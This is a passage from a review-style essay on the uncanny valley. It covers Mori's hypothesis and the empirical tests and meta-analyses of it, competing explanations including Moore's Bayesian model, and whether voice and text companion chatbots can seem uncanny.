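*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the English translation that Mori authorised, contains a graph with human-likeness on the horizontal axis and people's affinity for the thing on the vertical axis. An industrial robot is near the bottom left, because it looks little like a person and hardly anyone feels affection for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill, and a healthy human being is on the second, higher peak. Between the peaks affinity drops below zero, meaning that things in the valley repel people.

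Mori's main example of something in the valley is a prosthetic hand. Some models in 1970 had wrinkles, veins, fingernails and fingerprints, and looked real at a glance, though rather pink. Anyone who shook such a hand would find it limp and cold, and Mori thought the eerie feeling came with the discovery that it was artificial. A *bunraku* puppet, from traditional Japanese theatre, looks less realistic than the hand up close, but audiences watch from a distance and become absorbed in the play, so they can feel great affinity for it. Mori was letting the setting change how human-like the puppet seems, which makes the horizontal axis hard to define.

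Mori drew a separate curve for things that move, with higher peaks and a deeper valley. People feel nothing for a switched-off factory robot, but they warm to it slightly if its gripper moves like a human hand. A prosthetic hand becomes creepier when its fingers move. He also described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its smile looked happy at normal speed but creepy at half speed.

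He advised designers to aim for the first peak, because a moderate likeness already produces considerable affinity and trying for the second peak risks a fall into the valley. His examples were spectacles, which don't resemble eyes but can look charming on a face, and a carved wooden hand that kept the colour of the wood. For an artificial companion, this would mean something like the drawn character in the openly artificial design described earlier.

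Mori reported no measurements. In *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), an interview, he describes the valley as his intuition, meant more as advice to designers than as a scientific statement. No robots looked like people in 1970, but he had disliked wax figures since childhood, and the new electronic prosthetic hands gave him the same feeling. In the interview he still advised designers to stop at the first peak, before the valley, partly because a robot that looked exactly like a person didn't interest him.

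It is unclear what the vertical axis measures. Mori's word for it, *shinwakan*, is unusual in Japanese and has no exact English equivalent. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) lists three translations, "familiarity", "likability" and "affinity". The oldest, familiarity, is hard to interpret below zero, because something completely unfamiliar has no familiarity and it is hard to see how a prosthetic hand could have less than none. *Bukimi*, the word for the bad feeling, translates more easily as "eeriness". Researchers have therefore measured how much people like an agent, how eerie they find it and how familiar it seems, and have reported all three as tests of the same curve.

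### Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

A researcher who finds no valley can always say that her robots were not human-like enough to reach it, or that they were already past it. To test the hypothesis, she has to say beforehand what shape she expects and over what range. Suppose that *h* is human-likeness and *A* is affinity. The simplest equation that can produce all the shapes in dispute is a cubic:

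*A*(*h*) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*h*² + *b*<sub>3</sub>*h*³

| Shape | Terms needed | As human-likeness increases |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *b*<sub>1</sub> only | Affinity rises steadily or falls steadily |
| Single bend | *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> | Affinity can turn once, so it rises and then falls, or falls and then rises |
| Valley with both peaks | *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub> | Affinity rises, falls and rises again |

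A cubic can fit the data better than a line without showing a valley, because the curve may only flatten for a while and then keep rising. A valley requires the slope, *b*<sub>1</sub> + 2*b*<sub>2</sub>*h* + 3*b*<sub>3</sub>*h*², to equal zero at two different points, which means that *b*<sub>2</sub>² > 3*b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub>. *b*<sub>3</sub> must also be positive, so that the curve ends by rising, and both turning points must lie within the range of agents that people rated.

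According to Kätsyri and colleagues, researchers need at least three levels of human-likeness to show the valley, and the almost-human agents must be rated below both the more artificial and the fully human ones. To show the first hill as well, researchers need a fourth level at the mechanical end.

The choice of agents can produce any of these shapes. Suppose people would rate their liking for a toy-like robot at 30, an android at −20 and a real person at 70. A study with all three would show a valley. Without the toy-like robot, liking would rise with human-likeness, and without the person, it would fall.

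### Tests on faces and robots

Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix (2013), in *Does the uncanny valley exist?*, wanted to vary only human-likeness. They took four attractive computer-made faces, two male and two female, and degraded each in seven steps along two scales. One scale made the proportions less normal by enlarging the eyes and mouth. The other made the face look cruder by reducing the number of polygons, the small flat surfaces that make up a computer model. They analysed ratings from 162 students, who scored the faces for human-likeness, eeriness, fear, disgust and attractiveness.

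Eeriness fell steadily as the faces became more human-like, and a straight line accounted for 83% to 91% of the variation between images. Burleigh and colleagues compared the line with a single-bend curve and a cubic, using a score that rewards a close fit but penalises every extra term. From the scores they calculated how probable each equation was, assuming one of the three was right. The line was the most probable for all four faces, though not overwhelmingly, with probabilities between 0.44 and 0.66. The cubic had a probability of 0.37 for one of the female faces, and the single-bend curve had 0.42 for one of the male faces.

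In a second experiment, 47 students rated faces that changed from goat-like to human in seven steps. A straight-line relationship had a probability of practically zero. Faces around the middle of the human-likeness scale were eerier than a line predicted, and a cubic curve fitted best. Burleigh and colleagues had set a generous standard in advance, accepting either a bend or a cubic curve as support for the uncanny valley. The extra eeriness also appeared in faces about halfway between goat and human, whereas Mori expected it in faces that were almost human.

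Burleigh and colleagues concluded that designers needn't avoid realism as long as they don't mix human and non-human features. However, even their most human-like faces were computer models. It is somewhat reassuring that participants used the whole rating scale, but people can give a good digital face the top rating when they have no photograph of a real person to compare it with.

Other researchers have used real robots. Mathur and Reichling (2016), in *Navigating a social world with robot partners*, collected 80 photographs of robot faces from the internet and asked people to rate how likeable the faces were. They also made a series of six images that ran from fully robot to fully human. They found a valley in both sets, but the photographs included few faces at the very human end, where likeability should recover.

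Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020) filled that gap in *Uncanny but not confusing*, which is probably the best single test of the curve. They used 182 faces, 122 of robots and 60 of people, with more than a few faces in every part of the human-likeness scale. The 358 participants, mostly students, came from six colleges and universities in the United States, Hungary, the Netherlands and Italy. They rated human-likeness and likability about a week or more apart, so that one answer would be less likely to influence the other. Both scales ran from −100 to 100.

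| Point on the fitted curve | Human-likeness | Likability |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | −67.4 |
| Second peak | 93.2 | 59.6 |

This is a true valley, in which likeability falls by about 49 points and then rises by much more. It differs from Mori's in two ways that matter for design. Likeability fell well before the faces looked almost human. The least likeable ones still looked more mechanical than human, and participants almost always classified them as robots. The first peak was also below zero, so people mildly disliked even the best-rated of the plainly mechanical faces. Mathur and colleagues warn that a designer who follows Mori's advice might badly limit a robot's social success.

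That warning may be too strong. To keep emotion from distorting the results, the researchers accepted only faces with a roughly neutral expression, which excluded the cheerful toy robots that Mori had in mind for the first hill. A companion's designer, however, can make it smile. The recovery at the most humanlike end of the curve probably comes mostly from photographs of real people, so it shows that people like human faces but not that they would like an equally convincing android.

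Newer results disagree about the shape of the relationship. In 2025, *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* reported ratings of robots, androids and human faces. Androids scored lowest on liking, friendliness and how relaxed they made people feel, as the hypothesis predicts, though overall people rated them much more like robots than like humans. Robophilosophy's *The Uncanny Social Robot* describes an online experiment by Katharina Kühne and colleagues, presented in 2024, in which people liked robots less and found them more uncanny as human-likeness increased, and the relationship was linear. Burleigh and colleagues found a line sloping the other way. A study that sampled only the downward slope of Mori's curve would show the same pattern as Kühne's.

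### Reviews and meta-analyses

Kätsyri and colleagues searched the literature up to about 2014 and kept 17 articles that met their standards, which included a check that people saw the agents as differing in human-likeness. Only one of the eight studies that could have shown a valley did so clearly. It used pictures of prosthetic hands, and people found the intermediate ones eerier than either mechanical or real hands. Seven of nine studies supported a simple rise, with people preferring whatever was more human-like.

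The reviewers found no good test of Mori's claim that movement deepens the valley. Two studies had compared more and less human-like ways of moving, and people in both preferred the more human-like movement, with no dip. The reviewers counted how many studies reached statistical significance because too few reported the size of their effects. This is a crude method, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. The review also predates the large collections of robot photographs. *Understanding the Uncanny*, published two years later, concedes that the doubters have a point about the amount and consistency of the evidence, but notes that the two studies with the most robots (45 and 80) both found the valley.

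Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion about the uncanny valley in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*. They pooled 247 effects from 72 studies and found a large average effect (Hedges' *g* = 1.01). The less precise studies tended to report bigger effects, which is often a sign that disappointing results have gone unpublished. When they removed the 66 least precise effects, the average fell to 0.68. A further test, based on the distribution of significance levels, suggested that selective publication could not account for the whole effect.

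Even 0.68 may be too high, because the analysis left out 26 eligible studies that gave too little information to calculate an effect, mostly for results that were not significant.

More important, many of these effects don't test for a valley. Where they could, Diel and colleagues calculated separate effect sizes for the fall from the first peak and the climb to the second. The climb was large (1.34) and the fall about half that size (0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.86). The fall is more relevant, and it is still a medium-sized effect. If liking rose in a straight line with human likeness, people would still prefer real humans to androids, but they wouldn't respond worse to an almost-human agent than to a more mechanical one, as Mori's hypothesis predicts.

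The fall was weakest when researchers asked about positive feelings such as liking. Diel and colleagues argue that such questions are a poor measure of eeriness, because people tend to favour their own kind and may rate an eerie android well for being lifelike. They recommend asking about eeriness directly. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure eeriness, but it narrows the claim, because an almost-human companion could be creepier than a cartoon robot without being much less liked.

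Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, set stricter conditions. They included only robots that exist, seen in person, in photographs or in videos, and left out edited images, avatars and written descriptions. All the studies measured human-likeness and likability with the Godspeed questionnaire. This left 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots. From low to medium human-likeness, people liked robots better the more human-like they were, which fits both the first rise in Mori's curve and a straight line. Researchers had tested so few highly human-like robots that Mara and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether liking falls beyond that range.

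They also found that people rated moving robots as more human-like than still ones, but not necessarily as more likeable. This is weak evidence about movement, because the people coding the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved (their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect).

The two meta-analyses are compatible. Diel and colleagues show that many experiments have produced the effect, often with images made for the purpose. Mara and colleagues show that little is known about real robots at the level of human likeness where the effect should appear.

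### Why the results conflict

Researchers often make almost-human faces by morphing, which blends a picture of a robot or doll into a picture of a person. The pictures in the middle are the most heavily processed, so they are the most likely to have blurred edges or ghostly double features. They are also the pictures expected to fall into the valley. Burleigh and colleagues examined a well-known series from 2006 in which the robot had a black dot on its forehead. In the picture halfway to human, the dot looked as if it might be a bullet hole. In another study, two participants said they had judged faces by how much morphing noise they could see.

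The choice of starting pictures also affects whether a study finds a valley. Diel and colleagues noticed that studies tended to find no valley when they blended a human face with a matching avatar, but tended to find one when they blended it with a robot, an animal or a cartoon. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024) describes making five series of robot faces, each built around a robot that people online had called uncanny, and testing which one best reproduced the valley. This is a sensible way to get an uncanny face for a later experiment, but a series chosen this way isn't evidence that the valley is common.

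Morphing doesn't fully explain the valley, since Mathur and colleagues found one without it. In the analysis by Diel and colleagues, studies with separate existing characters or robots produced a larger average effect (1.20) than studies with morphs (0.94). However, photographs of different robots vary in lighting, pose and expression as well as in human-likeness. Only three studies in that comparison standardised these features. Their average effect was 0.82, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 1.77, so they provide little evidence either way.

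Findings also conflict for a simpler reason, which is that some studies include no agents near the human end of the scale. Few laboratories own a robot that could pass for a person, and without one, researchers can't test whether liking rises again after the valley. Mathur and colleagues describe the opposite problem in many studies of digital faces, which used as few as three images, all very human-like. If every face is already past the lowest point of the valley, liking can only rise as the faces become more human-like.

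The 72 studies in the meta-analysis also differed in how they measured people's reactions. They used 39 different measures of feeling and 14 indirect ones, such as how long people looked at a picture. A warm character can still be unsettling, and Diel and colleagues give the example of the train conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express*, who has a computer-made face. For similar reasons, Ho and MacDorman developed separate scores for humanness, warmth, attractiveness and eeriness in *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*. Mathur and colleagues, by contrast, used a single scale from unpleasant and creepy to friendly and pleasant, so their curve can't show whether people found the faces at the bottom eerie or just disagreeable.

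In almost all of this research, people also look at something instead of interacting with it. Diel and colleagues found only one paper with live encounters that met their criteria, and its effect was not significant. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* describes an experiment in which people interacted repeatedly with either a machine-like robot, Robovie R2, or a very human-like android, Geminoid HI-2. They liked the machine-like robot more, but how eerie they found a robot did not correlate significantly with how much they liked it. A friendly manner also made a robot more likeable, an effect that a study using photographs could not have detected. The experiment used only two robots, which is too few to show a valley-shaped curve.

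This gap is serious for companions. Mathur and colleagues had participants imagine asking the robot a question at a museum's information desk. But someone who talks to the same companion every evening has time to get used to its face, or to become increasingly bothered by it. Many companions have no face, and whether text or a voice can be uncanny is a separate question.

### Eeriness and trust

If eeriness made people trust an agent less, the valley would matter even to designers who didn't care whether their companions were likeable. The evidence that it reduces trust is weaker than the evidence for the valley itself. Mathur and Reichling had people decide, in an investment game, how much money to entrust to a robot whose face they could see. According to MindBlog (2015), a psychology research blog, trust followed the same curve as liking. The claim in the study's published highlights is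 only that the valley "may subtly alter" trusting behaviour.

Diel and colleagues found a significant effect when they grouped all measures of trust together, but not when they looked only at how much money people handed over. They also mention that Mathur and Reichling questioned whether players in their own game really treated the robot as having intentions or only acted as if it did. In Kühne's experiment, trust fell and uncanniness rose as robots became more human-like. This fits the idea that eeriness reduces trust, but human-likeness could equally have affected the two separately. Telling participants about a social setting for the robots raised trust and liking overall without changing the uncanny effect, so designers may be able to increase trust without first removing the eeriness.

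Entrusting a few coins to a photograph is also very different from telling a companion about a humiliating day at work. A person might find the companion's face slightly creepy and still confide in it, because it listens well and won't tell her colleagues what she said.

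## Why almost-human agents disturb people

The remedy for an eerie companion depends on what makes it eerie. If the cause is glassy eyes in a lifelike face, a designer can redraw the eyes or leave out the face. If the idea of a machine with feelings disturbs people, redrawing won't help, and a companion that exists only as text could be as creepy as an android. Developers of human-like AI interviewed for *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reported "uncanny" more often than any other undesirable trait.

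Some creepy things have nothing to do with the uncanny valley. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) counts only eeriness that comes from almost-human qualities, and excludes corpses, zombies and horror imagery. This distinction is useful for chatbots too. A chatbot that declares its love ten minutes into a conversation may be creepy for the same reason a person who did so would be, and the uncanny valley isn't needed to explain that reaction.

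### Mismatched features

According to perceptual mismatch theories, people feel uneasy when some of an agent's features look more human than others, as when a face has human skin but computer-made eyes. These theories predict that a face with mixed features will be eerier than one that is equally artificial throughout.

Chattopadhyay and MacDorman (2016), in *Familiar faces rendered strange*, tested this with photographs of six people, two animals and four objects, including a car and a washing machine. They built a computer model of each and blended it with the photograph in two ways. In one series, every feature became more real at the same rate. In the other, some features changed before the rest, so a face might have the eyes and mouth from the photograph but computer-generated skin. The researchers could compare that face with one whose features were all half real.

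In a study, 365 students rated inconsistent human faces as significantly eerier than consistent ones in six of ten comparisons, and inconsistent animals in seven of ten. The differences were modest, at most about half a standard deviation for the animals. Inconsistency made no significant difference to how eerie the students found objects, such as a washing machine with a real door and a computer-made front panel.

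The obvious advice is to make all of an agent's features equally human-like. *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa, 2026) cites studies in which the android Geminoid HI-2 became more uncanny when researchers gave it jerky movements or a voice that didn't fit. It is usually easier to make the most human-like feature less realistic than to make the least human-like one match it. For example, a drawn character with a slightly synthetic voice is consistent and cheap to produce.

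Chattopadhyay and MacDorman also assume that if people can tell a computer model from reality, the model must be inconsistent, because some features are harder to make realistic than others. This is plausible, and it would explain why expensive digital people can still look wrong. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who finds an eerie face that seems consistent can always look for a feature that is less realistic than the rest.

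### Conflict at a category boundary

Another explanation is that people try to sort what they see into "human" and "not human", and an android fits neither category well. *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley* proposes that near the boundary, the viewer lacks the evidence to decide, so the two categories compete, causing uncertainty and bad feeling. *Stimulus-category competition, inhibition, and affective devaluation* suggests that the viewer also suppresses one interpretation to settle the conflict, which makes her like what she sees less.

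If that is right, human-likeness has no special importance. A picture halfway between two familiar animals should also be unpleasant, and the most unpleasant point on any scale should be where people find it hardest to tell what they are looking at.

There is fairly poor evidence that almost-human agents disturb people because they are hard to categorize. In the experiment by Mathur and colleagues, people almost always classified the least likeable faces as robots, so those faces weren't at the boundary between robot and human. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman report that in an earlier study they found no increase in eeriness from uncertainty about what a thing was. Kätsyri and colleagues likewise found much better support for the mismatch explanation than for the ambiguity explanation.

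People may also dislike androids because they are unfamiliar. They see thousands of human faces and a fair number of robots, but hardly anything in between. *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley* considers this explanation. If it is right, the unease will fade as androids become common, whereas unease caused by conflict between categories might persist. For now, both explanations support making an agent obviously a machine, perhaps with blue skin or a visible seam.

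### Moore's model

In 2012 Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, published a mathematical model that combines the category boundary with mismatched cues. It builds on work by Feldman, Morgan and Griffiths on the perceptual magnet effect, in which people hear a speech sound as closer to a typical vowel than it is. Sounds on either side of a boundary therefore seem further apart than they are. In *Autonomous Social Agents*, Moore proposes that the same distortion affects how human something seems. If two cues are distorted differently, the viewer experiences "tension", which she may feel as eeriness.

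Suppose that a cue *S* indicates how human an agent is, from 0 for a machine to 1 for a person. The cue is imprecise, so the viewer combines it with what she knows about each category. For a category *c*, with average human-likeness *μ*<sub>c</sub> and variance *σ*<sub>c</sub>², her best estimate is

(*σ*<sub>c</sub>²*S* + *σ*<sub>s</sub>²*μ*<sub>c</sub>) / (*σ*<sub>c</sub>² + *σ*<sub>s</sub>²)

where *σ*<sub>s</sub>² is the uncertainty of the cue. The vaguer the cue, the more her estimate moves towards the category's average. She makes an estimate for each category and averages them, giving more weight to the category that better explains the cue. The result is the perceived human-likeness, *E*[*H*|*S*]. Three more equations lead to affinity:

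*D*(*S*) = *E*[*H*|*S*] − *S*

*V* = the variance of *D* across the cues

*F*(*S*) = *p*(*S*) − *kV*

*D* is the distortion of a cue, and *V* is the tension between cues. Affinity is *F* = *p*(*S*) − *kV*, where *p*(*S*) is the probability of meeting such a thing and *k* is the viewer's sensitivity to the tension. People like what is common and dislike conflicting cues.

Ueyama (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect*, gives values for a worked example. The human category is narrow, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A background category covers everything else, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The two categories are equally likely beforehand, and *k* is 150. The viewer has one vague cue (standard deviation 0.2), which might be a glimpse of how the agent moves, and one sharp cue (standard deviation 0.05), which might be a close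 view of its skin.

Consider the case of an agent whose true human-likeness is 0.7. Judging by the vague cue, there is a 49% chance that the viewer is looking at a person, because a person seen badly could easily give a reading of 0.7. This raises her estimate to 0.825. Judging by the sharp cue, the chance is only 0.1%, and her estimate is 0.698. The two distortions differ by 0.127. With two cues, *V* is the square of half that difference, about 0.004. Multiplying by 150 gives a penalty of 0.60, which is more than the 0.52 the agent gains from familiarity.

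| True human-likeness | Estimate from vague cue | Estimate from sharp cue | *p*(*S*) | *kV* | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.14 | 0.01 | 2.13 |

Each value of *p*(*S*) is a probability density averaged over the two cues, so it can exceed 1. Affinity rises, falls below zero and recovers, as in Mori's graph. The valley appears because one cue is vaguer than the other, even though both indicate the same human-likeness.

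However, the valley depends heavily on *k*. With *k* at 20 instead of 150, affinity at the first four points is 0.27, 0.35, 0.39 and 0.44, and the valley disappears. Differences in *k* could explain why some people find androids creepy and others don't, but unless researchers measure *k* separately, the formula can fit almost any result. Ueyama also moved the average of the human category from 1 to 1.25 to represent autistic children. In that simulation, which used no new measurements of children, affinity fell sharply and did not recover.

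Chattopadhyay and MacDorman tried to measure *k*, using a questionnaire about black-and-white thinking as a rough substitute. In a pilot study, Moore's original formula failed to predict eeriness, partly because it does not distinguish faces from objects such as washing machines. They replaced *p*(*S*) with people's own ratings of familiarity, and the revised predictions closely matched the eeriness ratings for human faces. Some of that success may come from the wording of the scales. The familiarity ratings included a scale from "rarely seen" to "common", and one of the eeriness scales ran from "ordinary" to "creepy", so people who rated a face as common would probably rate it as ordinary too.

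Honda and colleagues offer a newer model based on surprise. In their model, a viewer judges how likely an agent's appearance would be for a robot and for a person. Affinity falls when the appearance is unlikely for both, or when the agent's appearance and movement are not equally human-like. The model also predicts a shallower valley when people see the agent less clearly.

The researchers tested the part about appearance on 33 adults, using blends of robot and human faces. As they expected, blurring the faces raised familiarity ratings in the middle of the range, and they count three of their four predictions as supported. The blur result is less convincing because blurring also hides the ghostly edges that blending leaves behind. Their design recommendations are still sensible. They suggest matching what users expect a robot to look like, and using matte surfaces, rounded shapes or even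 a hat to draw attention away from fine facial detail.

### Sensitivity to small deviations

Diel (2023), in *At the fringes of normality*, argues that specialisation in perceiving something, as people have with faces, makes small deviations in it both easier to detect and more unpleasant. On this view, uncanniness rises linearly as a thing departs from its normal pattern, and it rises faster for things that people perceive with more skill. The uncanny valley would then be a by-product of this specialisation. This would explain why people accept a cartoon woman with eyes far too large for her head but are disturbed by a photorealistic woman whose eyes are even slightly out of place.

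Diel's theory predicts that training people on a category will make them more easily disturbed by deviations from it. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* describes a test with Greebles, invented creatures that psychologists use to study how people learn a new category. Becoming expert on Greebles made people find the deviating ones more uncanny. This is probably the cleanest evidence for the theory, because people have no idea what a Greeble should look like before the experiment, and a Greeble can seem wrong without passing for human.

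Similarly, *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions* reports that distortions are more uncanny in faces that are familiar, upright or realistic. This is hard to reconcile with theories that eeriness is an evolved alarm against disease, danger or unfit mates. A friend's face might be unsettling if the eyes were slightly closer together, but the same spacing would look fine on a stranger and wouldn't suggest illness in either. *Robots with Display Screens* cites evidence that infants show no uncanny valley effect until about twelve months, which also suggests that people have to learn what a face should look like before one can seem uncanny.

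Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared nine classes of theory by collecting ratings of ten kinds of stimuli from 136 people. The best performer was configural processing, the theory that people perceive a face as an arrangement of parts and react badly when the arrangement is off. It correctly predicted eight of nine effects, while perceptual mismatch predicted six. Configural processing is closely related to Diel's own theory, so a replication by a sceptic would be useful. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* also fits this explanation, because people can notice that a face looks wrong in that time but can hardly begin to wonder whether its owner has feelings.

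In practice, every gain in realism leaves less room for error. Diel's theory may also imply that familiarity with a companion makes people more sensitive to changes in it. Someone who talks to the same animated face every evening becomes an expert on it, so an update that shifts its mouth slightly could disturb her more than the original ever did. This could be true even though repeated contact made robots less uncanny in studies cited by Honda and colleagues. Through contact, people learn what is normal for a robot, and they then notice when it changes.

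### Machines that seem to feel

The explanations so far concern perception, but Gray and Wegner (2012) argue in *Feeling robots and human zombies* that human-like robots are unnerving because their appearance leads people to credit them with minds. They distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to sense and feel. People expect machines to have some agency but are disturbed when a machine seems to have experience.

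This explanation differs from others in predicting that a machine that doesn't look human will still unnerve people if they believe it can feel. Gray and Wegner found this with a computer that had no human-like appearance. The psychologists Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler extended the idea in a 2017 virtual reality experiment. Participants watched the same emotional conversation between two digital characters, and found it eerier if they thought an AI was talking on its own initiative. Stein and Ohler called this the "uncanny valley of mind", a term that Grundke and colleagues (2024) also apply to machines with advanced, human-like minds.

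Wang and colleagues (2020) propose nearly the reverse. They suggest that people first see an android as having a mind, then notice that it is mechanical and stop seeing a mind in it, much as they might dehumanise another person. Emory Magazine's *Uncanny Robots* says the researchers showed people human, android and mechanical faces for different lengths of time and asked how alive each one seemed. Neuroscience News' *Why Human-Like Robots Elicit Uncanny Feelings* reports that androids seemed less alive the longer people looked at them. That is good evidence that the impression of a mind fades, but a face can seem less alive without seeming eerie. If eeriness can appear within 50 milliseconds, this slower process can't be its only cause.

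Attributing a mind to a machine doesn't always unsettle people. In *Robots with Display Screens*, people thought a healthcare robot had more of a mind and a better personality when the face on its screen was more human-like. In a doctoral dissertation that includes virtual-reality experiments, Ratajczyk found that an agent's eeriness depended mainly on its appearance. The match between its apparent mind and its looks affected how likeable it was. These results suggest that the word "uncanny" may cover two reactions, a quick one to a face that looks wrong and a more reflective one to the idea that a machine could feel. The reflective reaction may also involve a threat to what people think makes humans special.

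This suggests designing a companion that is competent but doesn't claim to suffer or long for its user. How designers present it may also matter. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) cites evidence that robots presented as tools are less eerie than robots presented as able to act and feel, though few companies will want to market a companion as a tool.

### Voices

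People are as practised at hearing voices as at seeing faces, so Diel's theory predicts that voices can be uncanny too. In two experiments for the thesis, Diel found that deviation from typical organic voices best explained how uncanny a voice sounded. A voice can deviate without sounding robotic, for instance by stressing the wrong word or sounding cheerful when describing a funeral. Delivery was also the main sign that the speech systems tested by Li and colleagues were artificial, though recognising a machine is different from being disturbed by it.

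Research cited by Honda and colleagues shows that an agent also becomes more uncanny when its face and voice differ in naturalness. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, report that earlier studies found weaker uncanny effects for voice agents than for agents with bodies, but they also cite newer work in which the effect returned when a realistic voice was paired with a less natural interaction. An agent that answers the wrong question might therefore seem more uncanny with a very human voice than with a synthetic one.

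Improving only a companion's voice is risky because better speech raises expectations of everything else, including timing, memory and tact, and the companion may not meet them. If those abilities improve at the same rate, the problem may never arise.

### Text chatbots

A text chatbot has no eyes, skin or voice that could seem slightly wrong. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* ties the perception of minds in robots to their eyes. Diel found that writing can also be uncanny when the normal arrangement of the text is disturbed, but modern chatbots write fluent, well-formed sentences. Any unease would have to come from what the chatbot says or what the user believes about it.

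People still anthropomorphise chatbots that have no face. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that responsive, consistent and apparently purposeful conversation may be enough to make them do so. According to the review, giving a chatbot a robot face may discourage anthropomorphism less than designers hope, particularly in children. If attributing a mind were enough to cause unease, text companions should be unsettling.

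People who use companion chatbots mostly seem to feel the opposite. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) reports an early 2023 survey of 82 regular users of Replika and 135 people who didn't use companion chatbots. Users rated how the relationship had affected their social interactions, relationships with family and friends, and self-esteem. Non-users read a description of Replika and imagined the effects. Both groups also rated how human-like, conscious, and capable of experience and action the chatbot seemed.

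| Measure | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived human-likeness (1 to 7) | 4.33 | 2.99 |
| Correlation of human-likeness with perceived social benefit | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of experience with perceived social benefit | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Comfort if the chatbot really had emotions (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 3.05 |
| View of it becoming a living being (1 to 7, higher is better) | 5.69 | 2.78 |

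In Guingrich and Graziano's survey, people who credited a chatbot with feelings reported or expected more benefit from it, whether or not they used one. Gray and Wegner's theory would suggest that such people will like it less. When the researchers analysed the four perceptions together for users, overall human-likeness was the only one whose removal weakened the prediction of benefit, and perceived experience added nothing beyond it.

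Guingrich and Graziano surveyed people at only one point in time, so their study can't show that making a chatbot more human-like makes it more beneficial. They point out that people with unmet social needs may see a chatbot as human because they want company. They recruited users through Replika's forum on Reddit, where anyone who found the app creepy was unlikely to have stayed. They also fitted straight lines to their data, which can't reveal a valley. And finding a companion helpful doesn't rule out finding it slightly eerie.

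The non-users' answers are also less reassuring than the correlations. When asked about the chatbot having real emotions, they most often answered "very uncomfortable", as Gray and Wegner would expect. People can see benefits in a chatbot that only seems human and still dislike the thought of one that really feels. Users were much more comfortable with that thought, but the survey can't show whether using Replika changed their minds or they had always felt that way.

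Jayasiriwardene and colleagues had sixty participants talk to a text chatbot built on GPT-4.1 instead of asking them to imagine doing so. Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a problem with a team and a nightmare about being chased by a giant talking sandwich, and could adjust eight aspects of the chatbot's personality with sliders as they talked. Many described it in human terms, including as a close friend, and participants' trust in the chatbot afterwards was higher than their earlier trust in automated systems generally. The researchers report that uncanniness "did not emerge prominently".

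One participant called the chatbot "not quite human but also human at the same time", and meant it as praise, although the phrase is very close to a definition of the uncanny. Others complained that the chatbot was rigid or a little rude, as they might complain about a person. Another could imagine it as a good buddy while always remembering that it was a machine.

This evidence is encouraging but doesn't prove that text can't be uncanny. The researchers based their conclusion on participants' comments about a generally pleasant experience, and someone who felt slightly uneasy might not have mentioned it. Each conversation lasted only six exchanges. The sliders may also have protected participants by letting them turn down an unstable or neurotic personality before it became disturbing. Most companion apps don't offer quite this control, and their users may talk to the same character for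 years.

### What carries over to conversation

The explanations with the best evidence are mostly about faces, bodies and voices. Sensitivity to how a face is arranged can't affect someone reading text. Diel's broader principle could apply to conversation, since people also know well how conversations normally go. But the experiments on writing tested distorted or ambiguous language, not odd social behaviour. A chatbot that answers news of a death with a cheerful offer of recipes deviates from the normal pattern, but people may find it stupid or rude rather than disturbing.

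The mismatch explanation applies better to companions, because Moore's equations work for any two cues people use to judge how human something is. Moore suggests that conflicting cues could explain negative reactions in a range of social situations. A companion might, for example, speak intimately but remember nothing of yesterday's conversation. No one has shown that such a conflict produces the same eerie feeling as a bad digital face, so for now this is only a promising idea.

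Conflict between categories is unlikely to trouble someone who knows she is talking to software, however human it sounds, because she doesn't have to decide what it is. The conflict could arise with a companion designed to pass as human, when its user begins to suspect that it isn't. Category conflict was a weak explanation of why almost-human faces disturb people, and it is probably weaker still for text from an openly artificial companion.

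In principle, the attribution of feelings carries over to text most easily, since it needs only words. But the evidence from text is mixed, and regular users seem to welcome the apparent feelings that disturb other people. A better test would randomly assign newcomers to one of two equally warm chatbots, only one of which claims to have feelings, and measure how eerie they find it over several weeks. Users might find such claims touching at first and creepy later, or the other way round.

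## Optimal distinctiveness and whether it applies to machines

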